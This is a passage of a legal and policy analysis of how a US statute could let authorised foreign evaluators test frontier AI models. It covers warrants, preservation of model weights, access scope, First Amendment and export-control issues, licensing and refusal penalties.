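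The law should require an American official to authorise each evaluator by name and to state the model to be evaluated, the dates of the visit and the agreement under which it takes place. Nuclear plants already rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for this kind of confirmation, and the same requirement for AI evaluators would weaken the Appointments Clause objection that Yoo raised against chemical weapons inspectors.

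That objection is much stronger against one part of the MIRI draft, because a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a model by withholding written approval. A court might well call that substantial authority under federal law. To reduce the risk, an American official could make the decision after receiving the foreign inspectors' opinion, but China might then doubt that its inspectors' opinion counted.

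The statute would need to require checks on evaluators' ties to both companies and governments. The EU's rules leave out ties to governments. For challenge inspections, the draft treaty requires both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection to approve the team. An American developer should also have a short period, perhaps three days, to object to an individual evaluator and give reasons. The official would decide whether to uphold the objection, because a veto would let a developer reject every competent evaluator in turn.

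### Notice and preserving the model

The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs "timely access upon request", while the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes access at any time. A court would follow the bill rather than the summary, and the parties could argue for weeks about what "timely" means. A fixed deadline would be clearer, perhaps ten working days for a routine test, since the developer has to prepare computers and staff, and 24 hours for an investigation after an accident.

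Advance notice is riskier for an AI test than for a factory visit, because engineers can replace a model in minutes, while the owner of a centrifuge plant can hardly dismantle it overnight. The developer should therefore have to keep the model, its earlier versions and its test records unchanged from the moment it receives notice. It could immediately send the agency a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered them. Scher and Thiergart recommend a similar check that the code and weights in a test match those in training or everyday use. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court accepted that officers may guard records while an owner waits for a hearing, so a brief duty to preserve a model seems defensible.

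### Consent, warrants and the choice of model

The procedure in the Act of 2006, which is to seek consent first and then an administrative warrant, would suit AI developers with few changes. The affidavit for the warrant under the U.S. Code could serve as a template, with the model replacing the factory and the new agreement replacing the Protocol.

AI development fits badly within the exception that lets officials inspect closely regulated industries without a warrant. Officials have supervised the industry for only a few years, and most of what a general-purpose model does, such as drafting letters, is not inherently dangerous. Congress could declare that frontier models threaten public safety, which would help with the test in *Patel*, but the industry would still lack a long history of inspection. Requiring a warrant would be a small burden if the developer had to preserve the model while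 officials applied for one.

A neutral selection plan is easier to write for AI models than for parts factories. The government could test every model above the threshold before release and once a year afterwards. Officials would have no say in which models to test, so the judge would have little to question. A random draw would work less well, because there are so few developers that the same ones would come up repeatedly.

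To inspect outside the plan, an evaluator would need specific evidence. The MIRI draft allows a challenge inspection on "credible information about dangerous AI activities", which might be less than an American judge would accept. It also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country. The chemical weapons statute also caps routine inspections of most ordinary plants at 20 a year, but those are spread over thousands of sites. If ten AI developers shared 20 inspections, each could expect two a year.

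### What evaluators may see

The statute should explicitly grant access to the model's weights, source code, training records and a version without safety filters, most of which the EU's implementing regulation also names. Evaluators could start with the least sensitive method that answers their question. An unfiltered interface is enough to test whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but evaluators may need to fine-tune the weights to learn what thieves could do with a stolen copy.

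The exclusion of research data in the Act of 2006 would have to change, since it would keep evaluators from seeing safety tests. A workable clause would give evaluators access to the tests, training logs and incident records of the model under evaluation, but exclude unfinished products and methods unrelated to that model. The MIRI draft is far more demanding, because inspectors could refuse a training run if they did not get enough access to its data, though it does require staff to log their access and protect against copying.

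Evaluators will also want to interview staff, but a search warrant does not require anyone to answer questions. The draft treaty would let the researcher's home country oversee interviews, and it would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations. A US statute could bar companies from firing employees who cooperate, but the Fifth Amendment would prevent it from forcing people to give answers that might incriminate them.

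Managed access can hide a developer's other models and its customers' data. It can also hide the weights from an evaluator who needs only the model's answers. Scher and Thiergart describe doing this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It would hide the weights from the evaluators and the test questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Until the technology improves, the most sensitive tests should take place on the developer's premises, and evaluators should not take away any data or storage devices, as the MIRI draft requires.

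An American official should attend every test, and a remote evaluator should work through a connection that the official can monitor. The developer's staff could attend without reading the questions. The American agency could keep a sealed log and open it only if secrets leaked, instead of making the developer switch off its logs, as the EU can.

To deal with leaks, Congress could make disclosing business information punishable by prison, as Britain does, and let developers sue the US government, as the 1998 statute lets American companies do. Developers might need that right because a foreign state institute could claim immunity from a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests but offers no compensation for stolen secrets. A frontier developer might value its weights in the billions of dollars, so Congress would probably want to cap claims,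 though a low cap would give developers a fair reason to resist.

### Whether a remote test is a search

A foreign evaluator who questions a model through an ordinary paid account sees only what any customer sees, so the test would probably not count as a search. An order to open an unfiltered internal model is different because the company has kept that model private. Courts might compare the order to a subpoena for records or to a physical entry. A statute that gave the developer a hearing, or required a warrant if the developer refused, would meet the requirements under either comparison.

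A harder question is whether the government can make the developer's engineers help. A warrant lets officials look at what is there, but an AI test may require staff to load a model, remove its filters and set aside computers for weeks. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled on two lines. The order relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their work. The Court noted that the help was easy to give and that the FBI had to pay for it.

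Apple tested the limits of that ruling in 2016, when it resisted an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. It argued that the work was too burdensome and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on these arguments. Congress should therefore not rely on the All Writs Act to make AI developers help evaluators. The British and Canadian nuclear laws expressly require owners to help inspectors, and an American AI statute could do the same, with payment for unusual work.

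### Compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people or companies to express views, so it would be a bigger obstacle to some kinds of AI law than to others. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, both from 2024, the federal appeals court in San Francisco found that two Californian reporting duties for online companies were probably unconstitutional because they made companies express opinions on contested subjects. One duty made social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech, and the other made companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material.

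A law that made a developer publish its own view of a model's dangers might face a First Amendment objection. A duty to admit an evaluator is legally safer, because the evaluator writes the report and the developer does not have to agree with it. Reporting to an agency is also safer than publication. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington saw little First Amendment problem with a rule that made an investment manager disclose information only to a regulator.

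The access duty would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, although no court has decided a case about testing an AI model. A developer could argue that handing over source code is speech, and the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But officials often obtain protected material, such as letters and diaries, by warrant, and the protection limits how they search without preventing the search. The MIRI draft's ban on teaching and publishing some research would be much harder to defend. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban is constitutional.

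### A licence to train a model

Congress could avoid much of the warrant procedure by requiring a licence for the largest training runs and making developers admit evaluators as a condition of it. A developer that refused them could not lawfully begin its next run. The condition would be closely connected to the permission, as the Supreme Court required in *Cedar Point*. Belfield proposes making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance. This works like a licence but is easier to enforce, because officials can stop a shipment more easily than a computation.

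Requiring a licence has its own legal risk. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. A panel of the appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him in 1999, treating the licence as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. A developer could argue that requiring a licence to train a language model also amounts to requiring a licence to speak. The government would answer that it was regulating a dangerous industrial process, as it does with nuclear reactors. Its case would be stronger if the licence never depended on the opinions a model expressed.

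Developers change their models constantly, and requiring a new approval for every update would overwhelm the regulator. Rost describes how the Food and Drug Administration handles this problem for medical devices that use AI. The maker agrees with the agency in advance which changes it may make, and needs a new review only if it goes beyond them.

A licence does little about a company that trains in secret or a model that a developer finished before the law took effect. Inspectors would still need a warrant in those cases. American nuclear law already uses both methods, with licence conditions for reactors and a warrant procedure for the rotor-tube factory. An AI statute would probably have to do the same.

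### Export controls and classified work

Scher and colleagues describe the US rule on "deemed exports", which requires a company to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security before sharing controlled technology with a foreign person, even in a conversation inside the United States. A developer ordered to show controlled source code to a British evaluator might therefore break export law by obeying. In January 2025, the Commerce Department extended export controls to the weights of some of the largest unpublished models. It announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, but a later administration could restore it.

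Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access*, American officials resolve conflicts between inspection and export controls at nuclear sites case by case, even when the owner has consented to the visit. An AI statute should resolve them in advance by making the evaluator's authorisation serve as an export licence for the material it lists. The licence should also cover test results, since a model's detailed answers about weapons could be controlled technology. The evaluator would need separate permission to pass anything on.

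Large developers also work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The MIRI draft would reduce foreign inspectors' physical access to sensitive data centres and use more automated checks there instead. Congress would almost certainly add a national security exclusion like the one in the US Additional Protocol. It should let only the government invoke the exclusion, and limit it to the classified copy of a model, its data and the building that houses it. Otherwise, one defence contract could keep evaluators out of a whole company.

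Even with a narrow exclusion, a foreign evaluator who found a way to make the commercial model misbehave might also have found a weakness in the classified military copy, because the two may share most of their weights. Americans might accept that risk with British evaluators but not with Chinese ones, so the statute could let the depth of access vary by agreement. A treaty with China that gave both countries' evaluators equally shallow access would be weaker, but it might be the only kind that either government would sign.

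### Thirty days of refusal

The table covers a hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion that refuses for 30 days to let an authorised foreign evaluator test its newest model. It shows the most the developer would pay if Congress copied the daily rate in the Act of 2006 or the one in section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, and what the EU could fine it for refusing the EU's own evaluators.

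| Rule | Calculation | Maximum | Equivalent turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of 2006, civil penalty | 30 × $25,000 | $750,000 | About 8 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | 30 × $1 million | $30 million | About 5 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

The rate in the Act of 2006 would be negligible for this company, although it could hurt a small manufacturer. A rotor-tube maker with sales of $5 million would lose 15% of a year's sales. A developer that turned away both its annual auditor and its IVO might owe $60 million under the FRONTIER Act, which fines the two refusals separately. Even so, at $1 million a day, a single refusal would have to last more than four years for the fine to reach the EU's maximum. The EU's maximum does not rise with each day of refusal, so a developer that expected the full fine would have no further financial reason to give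 in.

Congress should keep the rule in the Act of 2006 that an ordinary refusal becomes an offence only after a judge has issued a warrant. If a refusal lasted 30 days and officials needed the first three to get a warrant, only 27 days would count, and the maximum penalty at that Act's rate of $25,000 a day would fall from $750,000 to $675,000.

A daily fine of 0.1% of yearly turnover would cost this company $50 million a day and reach the EU's maximum after 30 days. It would suit companies of very different sizes, though a developer would probably challenge it under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. For an unreleased model, the judge who issued the warrant could also bar the developer from releasing it until the evaluators finished testing it. The company would then lose sales for as long as it refused to admit them. An order to withdraw a model already in use would be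 harder to justify, because hospitals, banks and other customers would lose a service over a dispute they had no part in.
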